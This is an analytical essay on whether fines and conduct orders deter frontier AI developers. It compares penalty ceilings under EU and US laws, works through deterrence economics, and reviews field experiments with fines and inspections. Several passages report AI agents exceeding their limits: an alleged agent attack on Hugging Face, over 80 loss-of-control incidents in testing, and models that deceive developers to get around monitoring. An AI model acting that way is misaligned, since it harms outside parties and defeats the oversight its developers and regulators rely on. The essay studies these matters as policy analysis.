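# Do regulatory penalties on frontier AI companies deter future harm?

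## The penalties AI developers face and what deterrence means

A regulatory penalty is a fine or other sanction that a public authority imposes on a company for breaking a rule. Authorities in the European Union and the United States can penalize frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the powers written with these companies in mind are new. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the EU's AI Act in August 2026, and New York's equivalent law takes effect in January 2027. Few cases have concluded, so judging whether penalties work on these companies requires relying on theory and on the record of other industries.

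Deterrence means that a company avoids harmful conduct because it expects a penalty. Specific deterrence is the effect of a penalty on the later behaviour of the company that received it. For example, a developer fined for skipping a risk assessment might publish one with every later model. General deterrence is the effect on other companies that see the penalty. A rival might read about the case and hire people to check its own assessments.

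The sanctions take two main forms. A civil penalty is money that a company must pay the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. For example, a developer that hides a serious incident from California's authorities can owe up to $1 million. Damages, by contrast, go to the people harmed. A conduct order is a binding instruction from a court or regulator to do or stop doing something, such as an injunction against testing hacking agents on machines with an internet connection. An order can prevent harm without deterring anyone. If a court bans a dangerous test, the danger ends because the test ends, whether or not the company becomes more wary of breaking rules.

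### Who can penalise a frontier developer

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Office can demand technical documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines. Corrective measures can go as far as taking a model off the EU market. These powers cover American companies that offer their models in the EU, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and a company can be fined solely for refusing to hand over information.

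Under *Article 101*, the official text of its fining power, the European Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, show the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice of the EU can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Fines must also be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so the Commission has a legal duty to aim at deterrence.

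National data protection authorities enforce the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a developer trains a model on personal data without a legal basis, for example, the authorities can fine the company and order it to stop. The GDPR covers other dangers, such as an AI agent breaking into somebody's servers, only to the extent that personal data is involved.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, but it usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a first offence against the general ban on them. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting twenty years, and a company that later breaks the order owes a penalty for each breach. An FTC case against a frontier developer would therefore probably start with a conduct order and lead to civil penalties only if the company broke that order.

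State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, enforce consumer protection law and, in California and New York, the new frontier AI statutes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies to a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about risk, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue under the clause. The clause does not penalize harm itself, so a developer that follows its framework, reports on time and still causes a disaster owes nothing under SB 53, though other laws may apply.

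New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, penalises the same failures as California's SB 53 in almost the same words, but with a higher maximum for repeat offenders, as the statute's text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* shows. Amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also cut its penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

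California also has its Unfair Competition Law, an older and far broader statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* allows the attorney general, district attorneys and the lawyers of some large cities and counties to sue. The California Attorney General's table of fraud statutes lists both injunctions and civil penalties under the law, and the state is seeking both in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November 2026.

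### How the ceilings compare with revenue

| Law | Who enforces it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| GDPR | National data protection authorities | 4% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €20 million, whichever is higher |
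| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Unfair Competition Law | California's attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |

OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That is about $95,000 a minute, or $1 million every ten and a half minutes. Annualised revenue is imprecise because companies typically extrapolate it from a recent month or quarter, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports actual revenue of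 $10 billion for that quarter, and at that rate $1 million takes a little over thirteen minutes. On either figure, even the $10 million that California's legislators dropped equals less than two and a quarter hours of revenue.

A fixed sum also shrinks relative to a company's revenue as the company grows. *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes leaked accounts that put OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. OpenAI would take nearly two and a half hours to bring in $1 million at the 2024 rate, and forty minutes at the 2025 rate.

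A percentage cap solves this for a company of steady size. *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the AI Act counts the turnover of the whole corporate group. For Google or Meta, the 3% is therefore calculated on advertising revenue as well and comes to billions of dollars. The alternative of €15 million matters only to a company with turnover below €500 million, because above that 3% is the larger sum.

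For a company whose revenue multiplies within a year, though, a penalty based on turnover in the "preceding financial year" is much smaller relative to current revenue. Three per cent of OpenAI's 2025 turnover is $392 million, which is 0.8% of annualised revenue of $50 billion, or just under three days of sales. The research firm Sacra, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.585 billion for the whole of 2025 and $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Three per cent of the 2025 figure is about $138 million, an even smaller share than OpenAI's and equal to eighteen hours of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter.

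If a company's current annual revenue is *g* times the preceding year's, the nominal 3% cap equals 3%/*g* of current revenue. For OpenAI, *g* is about 3.8, so the cap is about 0.8% of current revenue. For Anthropic, *g* is nearly 15 when third-quarter revenue is annualized, so the cap is about 0.2%.

If "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law, this lag would let a slower procedure raise the maximum fine for as long as the company kept growing. The Commission could fine Anthropic at most $138 million in December 2026. If it waited until January 2027, the maximum for the same conduct would be at least about $1 billion, because Anthropic's revenue had already reached $33.242 billion by the end of September.

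Penalties set "per violation" are harder to estimate because they depend on what a court counts as a violation. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a misleading blog post that counts as one violation costs a developer at most $2,500, less than two seconds of OpenAI's sales. If the court counts each customer who was misled, a million customers bring the maximum to $2.5 billion, more than six times the AI Act cap for OpenAI. SB 53 leaves similar room for argument over whether a missing risk assessment is one violation or a new one each day. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group alleges three breaches by OpenAI. If each breach counts once, the penalty would be at most $3 million, though OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

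A company's revenue is a poor measure of its incentive to break a rule, which depends on how much the violation would save or earn. Writing up an assessment that staff have already carried out might cost a few weeks of salaries, and a $1 million penalty could easily exceed that. By contrast, if releasing a finished model would add a tenth to annual revenue of $50 billion, each week of delay costs about $96 million in sales. The fine needed to outweigh such a gain also depends on the chance of getting caught, which economists include in their formula for an optimal fine.

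OpenAI could afford to pay fines at these ceilings. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, a report by Where's Your Ed At on the company's audited accounts, gives its 2025 spending as $34 billion. The largest fine under the AI Act would equal about four days of that spending. A company that runs at a heavy loss in order to grow may not change course to avoid such a fine if doing so would slow its growth.

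Conduct orders have no dollar limit, and they can cost a company more than any fine in the table. If a fifth of OpenAI's sales came from the EU (an assumption for illustration), an order taking its models off that market would cost it about $27 million a day in revenue. The loss would exceed the 3% fine after two weeks. Such orders give the AI Office a stronger threat than fines alone, if the Commission is willing to issue them.

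### What would count as evidence of deterrence

The maximum penalties show what authorities may do, but they leave three questions open. The first is whether a penalty changes what the company and its rivals do next. The second is how much compliance effort a single case produces, meaning the staff, money, delay and design changes that a company devotes to meeting a rule. The third is whether governments will act against their own leading AI companies at all when they see those companies' success as a national interest. A penalty might have a real effect that is too small to matter, such as one more policy document. A penalty that would work very well might also never be imposed, because no government wants to do it.

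Evidence of deterrence has to show that a company behaved differently than it would have without the penalty. If a developer pays a fine in March and has doubled its monitoring staff by June, the fine may be the reason. But the incident behind the fine may also have frightened customers, or the developer may already have been about to test a model that needed closer monitoring. The case for deterrence is stronger if the change came after the penalty rather than straight after the incident, if it concerned the conduct that the authority punished, and if similar companies outside that authority's reach did not make it. Postponing a release or giving up a risky experiment is also more convincing evidence than publishing a new set of principles, which usually requires little sacrifice.

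General deterrence is even harder to establish among frontier AI developers. Studies of ordinary industries can compare hundreds of factories, some near a recent penalty and some far from one. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, and they all learn of a penalty at about the same time, so statistical comparisons will reveal little. The useful evidence will probably come from case histories that show who decided what, when they decided it, and what reasons they recorded.

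It is tempting to count incidents instead. A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI agent acts outside the limits its developer set, and if penalties deter, there should be fewer of them. Outsiders, however, see only the incidents that a developer both notices and discloses:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents a year, detects 60% of them, and discloses half of those, so the public sees 30. If a fine makes its lawyers cautious and it discloses only a quarter of what it detects, the public sees 15. The fine seems to have halved the danger, but nothing has become safer. If the fine instead works as intended, actual incidents might fall to 80, while better monitoring catches 90% of them and the company discloses 80% of those. The public would then see about 58, nearly twice as many as before the fine, even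 though actual incidents fell by a fifth.

Both shares are currently far below 100%, if California's allegations are right. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has yet weighed these claims. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only when Hugging Face told it days later. If that account is right, OpenAI could not have reported the attack before then.

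The reporting rules also have gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control must be reported when it causes death or bodily injury, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring must also be reported, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Many escapes from a test environment would fall under neither rule. Developers must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, so a company that looks less carefully for incidents will have fewer to report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, once a year starting in 2027. In Europe, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging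 Face attack from a company blog post, according to Gao.

A better measure would keep detection constant, for instance by having the same inspectors run the same tests on every developer before and after a penalty. The AI Office could run some of these tests under its power to evaluate models, but testing a model on the European market would reveal little about how its developer contains unreleased experimental models.

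## Economic theory: how large and how likely a penalty must be

In the standard economic theory of deterrence, a penalty is a price that an offender pays only some of the time. The theory goes back to an essay on crime by the economist Gary Becker (1968), who assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. This is debatable for a burglar but seems to fit a company with lawyers and a finance department better, although the people inside a company have their own careers to protect.

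### Becker's formula

Suppose a frontier AI developer can take a precaution that costs *c*. If it does not, outsiders suffer harm *h*, and the company suffers losses *L* of its own, such as repairs and departing customers. It also faces a fine *F*, which it ends up paying with probability *p*. Skipping the precaution therefore costs the company *pF* + *L* on average, and a company that cares only about the average takes the precaution when

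*c* < *pF* + *L*

Society bears the outsiders' harm as well as the company's losses, so the precaution is worth its cost when

*c* < *h* + *L*

The two conditions coincide when *pF* = *h*, which gives the size of the fine:

*F* = *h*/*p*

In their encyclopedia entry *Law, Public Enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) say that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had essentially the same formula in 1789. They add that if imposing a fine costs the state *k*, the fine should rise to *h*/*p* + *k*, because the violator causes that expense too.

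If a violation causes $200 million in harm and the company has a 10% chance of having to pay, the fine must be $2 billion for the expected fine to equal the harm. A 10% chance is plausible. If a regulator learns of half of all violations, opens a case on half of those and wins 40% of its cases, companies pay for 10% of violations.

A 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the cap in California, amounts to an expected penalty of $100,000. A developer facing no other losses would not spend $5 million to prevent an incident that causes $200 million of harm. If the incident would also lose it $10 million in business, it would take the precaution even without a fine. Penalties therefore matter most for violations that customers never hear about, which are also the hardest for regulators to detect.

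The formula also applies to precautions that only make harm less likely, as most AI precautions do. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of the $200 million accident from 5% to 1%. It is worth 4% of $200 million, or $8 million, to the people at risk. A $2 billion fine with a 10% chance of being paid after an accident gives the company the same $8 million incentive to take the precaution. Under the $1 million cap, the incentive is only $4,000.

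The formula aims to deter only violations that cause more harm than the company gains. A company that gains $300 million by causing $200 million of harm would pay $200 million in fines on average, so it would go ahead. Under the theory this is a good outcome, because the gain exceeds the harm. To deter every violation, a legislature must base the fine on the company's gain instead, which here means a fine above $3 billion. Becker quotes Bentham's version of this rule, that the punishment must outweigh the advantage of the offence, and grants that no sum could compensate for the harm of crimes such as murder. Legislators who write safety rules to prevent deaths probably have the stricter standard in mind.

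### What a month's delay costs

For a frontier developer, the largest part of *c* may be lost time. OpenAI's revenue is about $4.2 billion a month based on its annualised rate, or $3.3 billion based on its third quarter. If a month's delay cost the full $4.2 billion, a fine with a 10% chance of being paid would have to reach $42 billion to outweigh it. That is more than a hundred times the $392 million maximum fine that the AI Act currently allows against OpenAI.

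But $4.2 billion is an upper bound on the sales at stake. A company that postpones a new model goes on selling its old ones, so it loses only the sales the new model would have added. Some customers will simply buy a month later. The company also saves the computing costs of serving the sales it loses. If the new model would add a tenth to sales, a month's delay puts $417 million of sales at stake. If half of those sales would arrive later anyway, and computing costs would take half the revenue from the rest, the loss is about $104 million. The AI Act's maximum fine would outweigh that loss if the chance of paying it exceeded 27%.

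These figures exclude the value of being ahead of competitors. Executives who believe a month's lead could decide who dominates the market may value that lead at far more than a month's sales.

### Sanctions in a race between developers

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues modelled such a contest in 2021, in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*. Two developers race to complete *W* steps of development, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. A safe developer pays for precautions and completes one step per round. An unsafe developer skips them and completes *s* steps, with *s* greater than 1, but has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Both also earn a small income along the way. When the prize is large enough to swamp that income and the cost of precautions, the average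 payoffs per round are roughly these:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | *B*/2*W* | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − *r*)*sB*/*W* | (1 − *r*)*sB*/2*W* |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a developer that is equally likely to meet either kind of rival earns more by being unsafe if *r* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). In the model, developers copy whichever behaviour earns more, so unsafe development spreads.

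If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, each developer prefers to cut corners even though both would gain if neither did, so a sanction on unsafe developers can help. Above 78%, fear of its own disaster is enough to keep a developer careful. Below 33%, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, and sanctions only slow progress that the model counts as beneficial. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

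In the 2021 model, safe developers punish unsafe ones, and doing so slows the safe developers too. Suppose punishment slows an unsafe developer from 1.5 steps per round to 0.9, and its safe rival from 1 to 0.7. The unsafe developer still wins. If punishing slows the safe developer by only 0.05 steps per round, it moves at 0.95 and wins. The sanction must slow the unsafe developer more than the safe one, and the difference must exceed the speed gained by cutting corners. If a regulator investigates instead, careful companies avoid most of this slowdown, unless its inspections delay every company.

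The argument that sanctions can over-regulate depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Once the model counts other victims, the range in which racing unsafely is the better outcome shrinks. The thresholds also change a lot with how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions. If skipping them makes it only 1.1 times as fast, sanctions start to help at a disaster risk of 9% instead of 33%. Nobody has measured the speed advantage or the disaster risk for a real developer, so the model is better at showing how sanctions could backfire than at predicting whether they will.

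In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), Han and colleagues proposed letting developers pledge to act safely and sanctioning only those that break their pledge. In their model, this produces safe behaviour where the risk is high without slowing development where the risk is low. SB 53 similarly holds developers to their own safety frameworks, but it requires large developers to publish one.

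### When a company cannot pay

A fine cannot take more than a company has. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of somebody with assets of $30,000, who will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Likewise, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only $100 million.

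Large AI developers have far more money, but they could also do far more damage. Suppose a company with $130 billion, the sum that Forlini's source reported for OpenAI, runs a 2% risk of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a precaution would cut that risk to 1%. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but only $1.3 billion, or 1% of $130 billion, to the company. Smaller AI companies can run out of money much sooner.

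Shavell proves that under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, companies with fewer assets take less care, and those with few enough take none. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. In the trillion-dollar example, the precaution would save the company its whole expected payment of $2.6 billion, instead of half of it as under strict liability. If the precaution costs $2 billion, the company would take it only under the negligence rule.

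Insurance could cover harm that exceeds a company's assets, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. A law can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell points out that this improves safety only if insurers can observe how careful a company is and charge accordingly. An insurer can check whether a developer has installed a monitoring system, but will find it harder to tell whether the staff take the alerts seriously.

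The state can also penalise risky conduct before anyone gets hurt. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it after the tank bursts. The earlier fine can be much smaller because it only has to match the expected harm. In the trillion-dollar example, skipping the precaution adds $10 billion of expected harm, so a $10 billion fine would be enough if regulators caught every violation, and a $100 billion fine if they caught a tenth. The company could pay either sum, but someone has to estimate the risk in advance. SB 53 also penalises conduct, but it caps fines at $1 million, one ten-thousandth of the smaller fine.

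In *No Soul to Damn* (1981), the law professor John Coffee described a related limit, which depends on the company's gain and not on the harm it does. In his example, a corporation worth $10 million can gain $1 million by committing a crime, with an 8% chance of getting caught. Deterring the crime would take a fine of $12.5 million, which the corporation cannot pay, so raising the fine further makes no difference. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap, and it arises whenever the chance of punishment is lower than the gain divided by the company's wealth.

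The richest developers could pay a fine large enough to deter them unless punishment were very unlikely. For a company with $130 billion that gains $417 million from an early release, the chance of punishment would have to be below 0.3%. Legal caps on fines are a much tighter limit. A maximum fine of $392 million can't outweigh that gain even if punishment is certain. However, a legislature can raise a cap, while it can do nothing about a company's lack of money.

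Coffee also gives a reason to expect a low probability of detection. Economists tended to study price-fixing, which is easier to detect because many companies share the secret and a newcomer to the market can expose it. A company can keep a safety violation to itself, and the victims may never learn what caused their injury. A developer that quietly drops a safety test is even harder to catch, because there may be no victim.

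### Managers who do not bear the fine

The analysis so far treats the company as a single decision-maker. Coffee objected that the person who breaks the rule faces different odds from the company. A crime might carry a 40% risk of getting caught, which is enough to deter the company, while a middle manager who obeys the law has a 50% chance of being fired for missing a profit target. The manager may well choose the crime, because the shareholders would pay the fine. A bigger fine does not change that choice unless the company finds a way to pass the risk on to the manager.

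Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company facing the right expected fine will monitor its employees and write their contracts so that they have good reason to avoid harm. Coffee doubts this because employees can hide misconduct from their employer as well as from the state, and because a company that the state cannot fine heavily enough has little incentive to look for it. He proposes pursuing both the company and the individual. Polinsky and Shavell also see a case for prison where employees could cause more harm than they could ever pay for, since an employer can threaten them only with financial penalties.

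It is unclear how well this argument applies to frontier developers. Coffee placed most corporate crime in the lower and middle ranks of decentralised companies, where head office sets profit targets and ignores how the divisions meet them. At a frontier developer, top executives probably decide whether to release a major model, and they often own shares. A founder with 5% of the company would bear $100 million of a $2 billion fine. The argument better fits a research manager who skips an isolation check because an experiment is behind schedule.

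### Catastrophes after which nobody can collect

Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases like these. If he is right, courts could collect everything companies can pay and still leave them with too little reason to be careful.

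Weil's answer is to collect earlier, when a system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. The victim would receive punitive damages, which are a payment on top of compensation. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the award *S* in a single case:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

*N* is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that no court could make the developer pay for. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *CT* is all the compensable harm expected from the conduct. *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk. *EA* is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

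Suppose a developer ran a 1 in 10,000 risk of a catastrophe valued at $100 trillion, so that *N* is $10 billion. If its conduct was expected to cause $100 million of ordinary damage and one victim lost $10 million, that victim's share is a tenth, and the punitive award is $1 billion. If the precautions that would have protected this victim reduce the catastrophic risk only half as much as the average, the award drops to $500 million. Ten typical cases would total $10 billion, so the developer would on average pay for the risk of catastrophe even if no catastrophe happened.

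The award depends on a probability that nobody knows. A jury that put the risk at one in a million would award $10 million instead of $1 billion. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the proposal, also lists two legal obstacles. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that did not occur. A legislature could change both rules and, according to the summary, is more likely to do so than the courts.

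A deeper problem is that the proposal depends on near misses. In the discussion beneath the summary, Weil concedes that it would work poorly if developers expected few near misses, and that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. The factor *EP*/*EA* is meant to discourage this by making the award largest where the same precautions would reduce the risk of both. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like the sort of event Weil has in mind, because the agents exceeded their limits and an identifiable company could sue.

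Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see them as a way to fill the gap until governments regulate AI directly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Where a single accident could cause irreversible harm, a conduct order has an advantage over fines and damages because it does not depend on collecting money afterwards.

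### Does certainty matter more than severity?

Criminologists often say that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its harshness. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, apply this to AI and conclude that governments may gain more from better monitoring than from higher statutory penalties. They rely on a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which deals mainly with policing and prison, so its findings may not apply to companies.

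In Becker's formula, the expected penalty is *p* × *F*, so doubling the probability of a fine raises it as much as doubling the fine itself. If anything, the theory favours severity, because a higher fine costs the state almost nothing while more inspectors cost money. Polinsky and Shavell show that in the simplest version of the model, the state should set the fine as high as possible and spend less on detection.

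Becker proved that raising the probability of a fine deters people who like risk more than raising its size by the same percentage, and that the opposite holds for people who dislike risk. A company facing a fine close to its total worth behaves as if it liked risk, because bankruptcy caps its losses. For example, a company worth $10 billion that faces a 5% chance of a $10 billion fine has an expected loss of $500 million. Doubling the probability raises that to $1 billion, while doubling the fine leaves it unchanged because the company can't lose more than it has. Coffee also cites role-playing experiments in which business people made riskier choices in small groups than alone, but suspects that groups may simply be more optimistic.

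More certainty cannot rescue a fine that is too small. The expected penalties below show how far it can go:

| Maximum fine | 10% chance of paying | 50% chance | Certain to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, one violation) | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $392 million (AI Act, for OpenAI in 2026) | $39 million | $196 million | $392 million |
| $2 billion (the worked example) | $200 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |

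Under the AI Act, better detection can raise the expected penalty above the $104 million cost of a delay, with the crossover falling between the first and second columns. Under SB 53 it cannot do this for a single violation, because even a certain fine is about a hundredth of that cost. The advice to invest in monitoring is therefore sound only where the maximum fine exceeds the cost of compliance. SB 53 may meet that condition for inexpensive duties such as filing a report.

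Regulators can learn of more violations without hiring anyone if they reduce fines for companies that report themselves. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that the reduced fine should be slightly less than the expected penalty. A company facing a 10% chance of a $2 billion fine would pay slightly under $200 million if it reported itself. It would have almost as much reason as before to avoid the violation, and the regulator would learn of the problem early enough to limit the damage. The discount fails if reporting also exposes the company to private lawsuits that cost more than the discount saves.

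Fines deter less when regulators make mistakes about which companies broke the rule. Suppose a regulator wrongly clears 20% of the guilty companies it investigates and wrongly fines 10% of the innocent ones. Breaking the rule then raises an investigated company's chance of a fine from 10% to 80%. Only that 70-point increase deters the company, so by Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning the $2 billion fine has to rise to about $2.9 billion to make up for the errors. Both kinds of mistake are likely while experts still disagree about what a safe AI system is.

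Managers respond to how likely they think a penalty is, which can differ greatly from the real probability. If they treat a 2% chance as zero, the size of the fine does not matter to them. One well-publicised case might raise their estimate even if the regulator's detection rate stayed the same, so Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the publicity may matter more than the penalty's effect on the company that pays it.

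## Experiments with fines and inspections

In Becker's model, a fine may be too small to matter, but it should never encourage the conduct it punishes. Researchers can test this by imposing fines or inspections on randomly chosen people or companies and comparing their behavior with that of the rest. If the groups differ, the fine or inspection is the likely cause. Nobody has run such an experiment on frontier AI developers, so the evidence comes from studies of parents, factories, managers answering questionnaires and, most recently, language models.

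### The day-care fine

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent came late. The economists counted late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four changed nothing. The six centres withdrew the fine at the start of week 17.

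| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness in the six centres roughly doubled and did not fall back when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and concede that they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that parents learned from the fine how mild the penalty for lateness was. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents might have feared that being late too often would lead to something serious, such as losing the child's place. The fine convinced them that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed the centre was lenient after it ended. The second explanation is that parents had been reluctant to exploit a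 teacher's kindness, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy without guilt. This fits the last four weeks less well, because the guilt might have returned once parents stopped paying.

The fine was too small, and Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough one would have worked. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was close to the market price of the childcare. Their result therefore applies to small fines, which can be worse than no fine when they cost less than the breach is worth to the offender.

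Ten centres in one part of one city are a small sample. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with ten centres and the same fine, and found that lateness rose again, most among families that had often been late before. But fines on late parents have reduced lateness in other settings, so the effect is not general.

The explanation based on information seems more relevant to AI developers, because their relations with new regulators are similarly undefined. A developer in California cannot yet know how harshly the attorney general will treat a missing safety report. In Gneezy and Rustichini's formal model, the owner of a day-care centre is either severe or mild, and she reveals that she is mild by charging a fine. Developers could likewise conclude from a small first settlement under SB 53 that the attorney general is mild. They would have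 less reason to think so if the company that settled still faced a conduct order or private lawsuits after paying, since the fine would not be the worst possible consequence.

### Inspections assigned by lottery

Some regulators choose whom to inspect by lottery, which lets researchers study real enforcement. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, with no detectable loss of sales or jobs. An inspection can combine a visit, advice, an order to fix hazards and a fine, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

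The same researchers then studied a larger federal programme. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, describes a sample of 13,251 workplaces with very high injury rates. Serious injuries fell by 3% at workplaces chosen by lottery for inspection and by 4% at those that inspectors visited. The result of this preregistered analysis narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

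The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection had a larger effect, preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The lower estimate covers four years and understates the effect of inspections because it doesn't correct for the 24% of unselected workplaces that inspectors later visited anyway. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost roughly $1,400 on the higher estimate and $4,300 on the lower one.

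*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat that doubled the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Those plants increased their compliance only slightly. The researchers suspect that the extra visits were poorly targeted. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, half get less than one visit a year, while those it expects to pollute most may get ten. The random visits therefore went largely to plants that the regulator had some reason to skip. Using a simulation based on the experiment, rather than a direct comparison, the researchers estimate that a visit the regulator assigns reduces pollution three times as much as a random one.

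Targeting probably explains part of the difference from the American results. The federal lottery drew only from workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, so even random visits reached dangerous places. Incentives probably matter too, because employers pay for part of the harm from injuries through compensation claims, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. An employer may therefore fix a hazard once an inspector points it out, even without a fine, while the owner of a polluting plant has little reason to clean up unless a penalty follows the visit. The contrast is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures, since a 3% or 4% fall in injuries is also slight.

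If an AI developer's agents delete customers' files, the company loses business, so an inspector who finds the fault helps the company. If a developer runs a small risk of a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, its position is closer to a polluter's, and inspections without penalties would probably achieve less.

### Managers and hypothetical crimes

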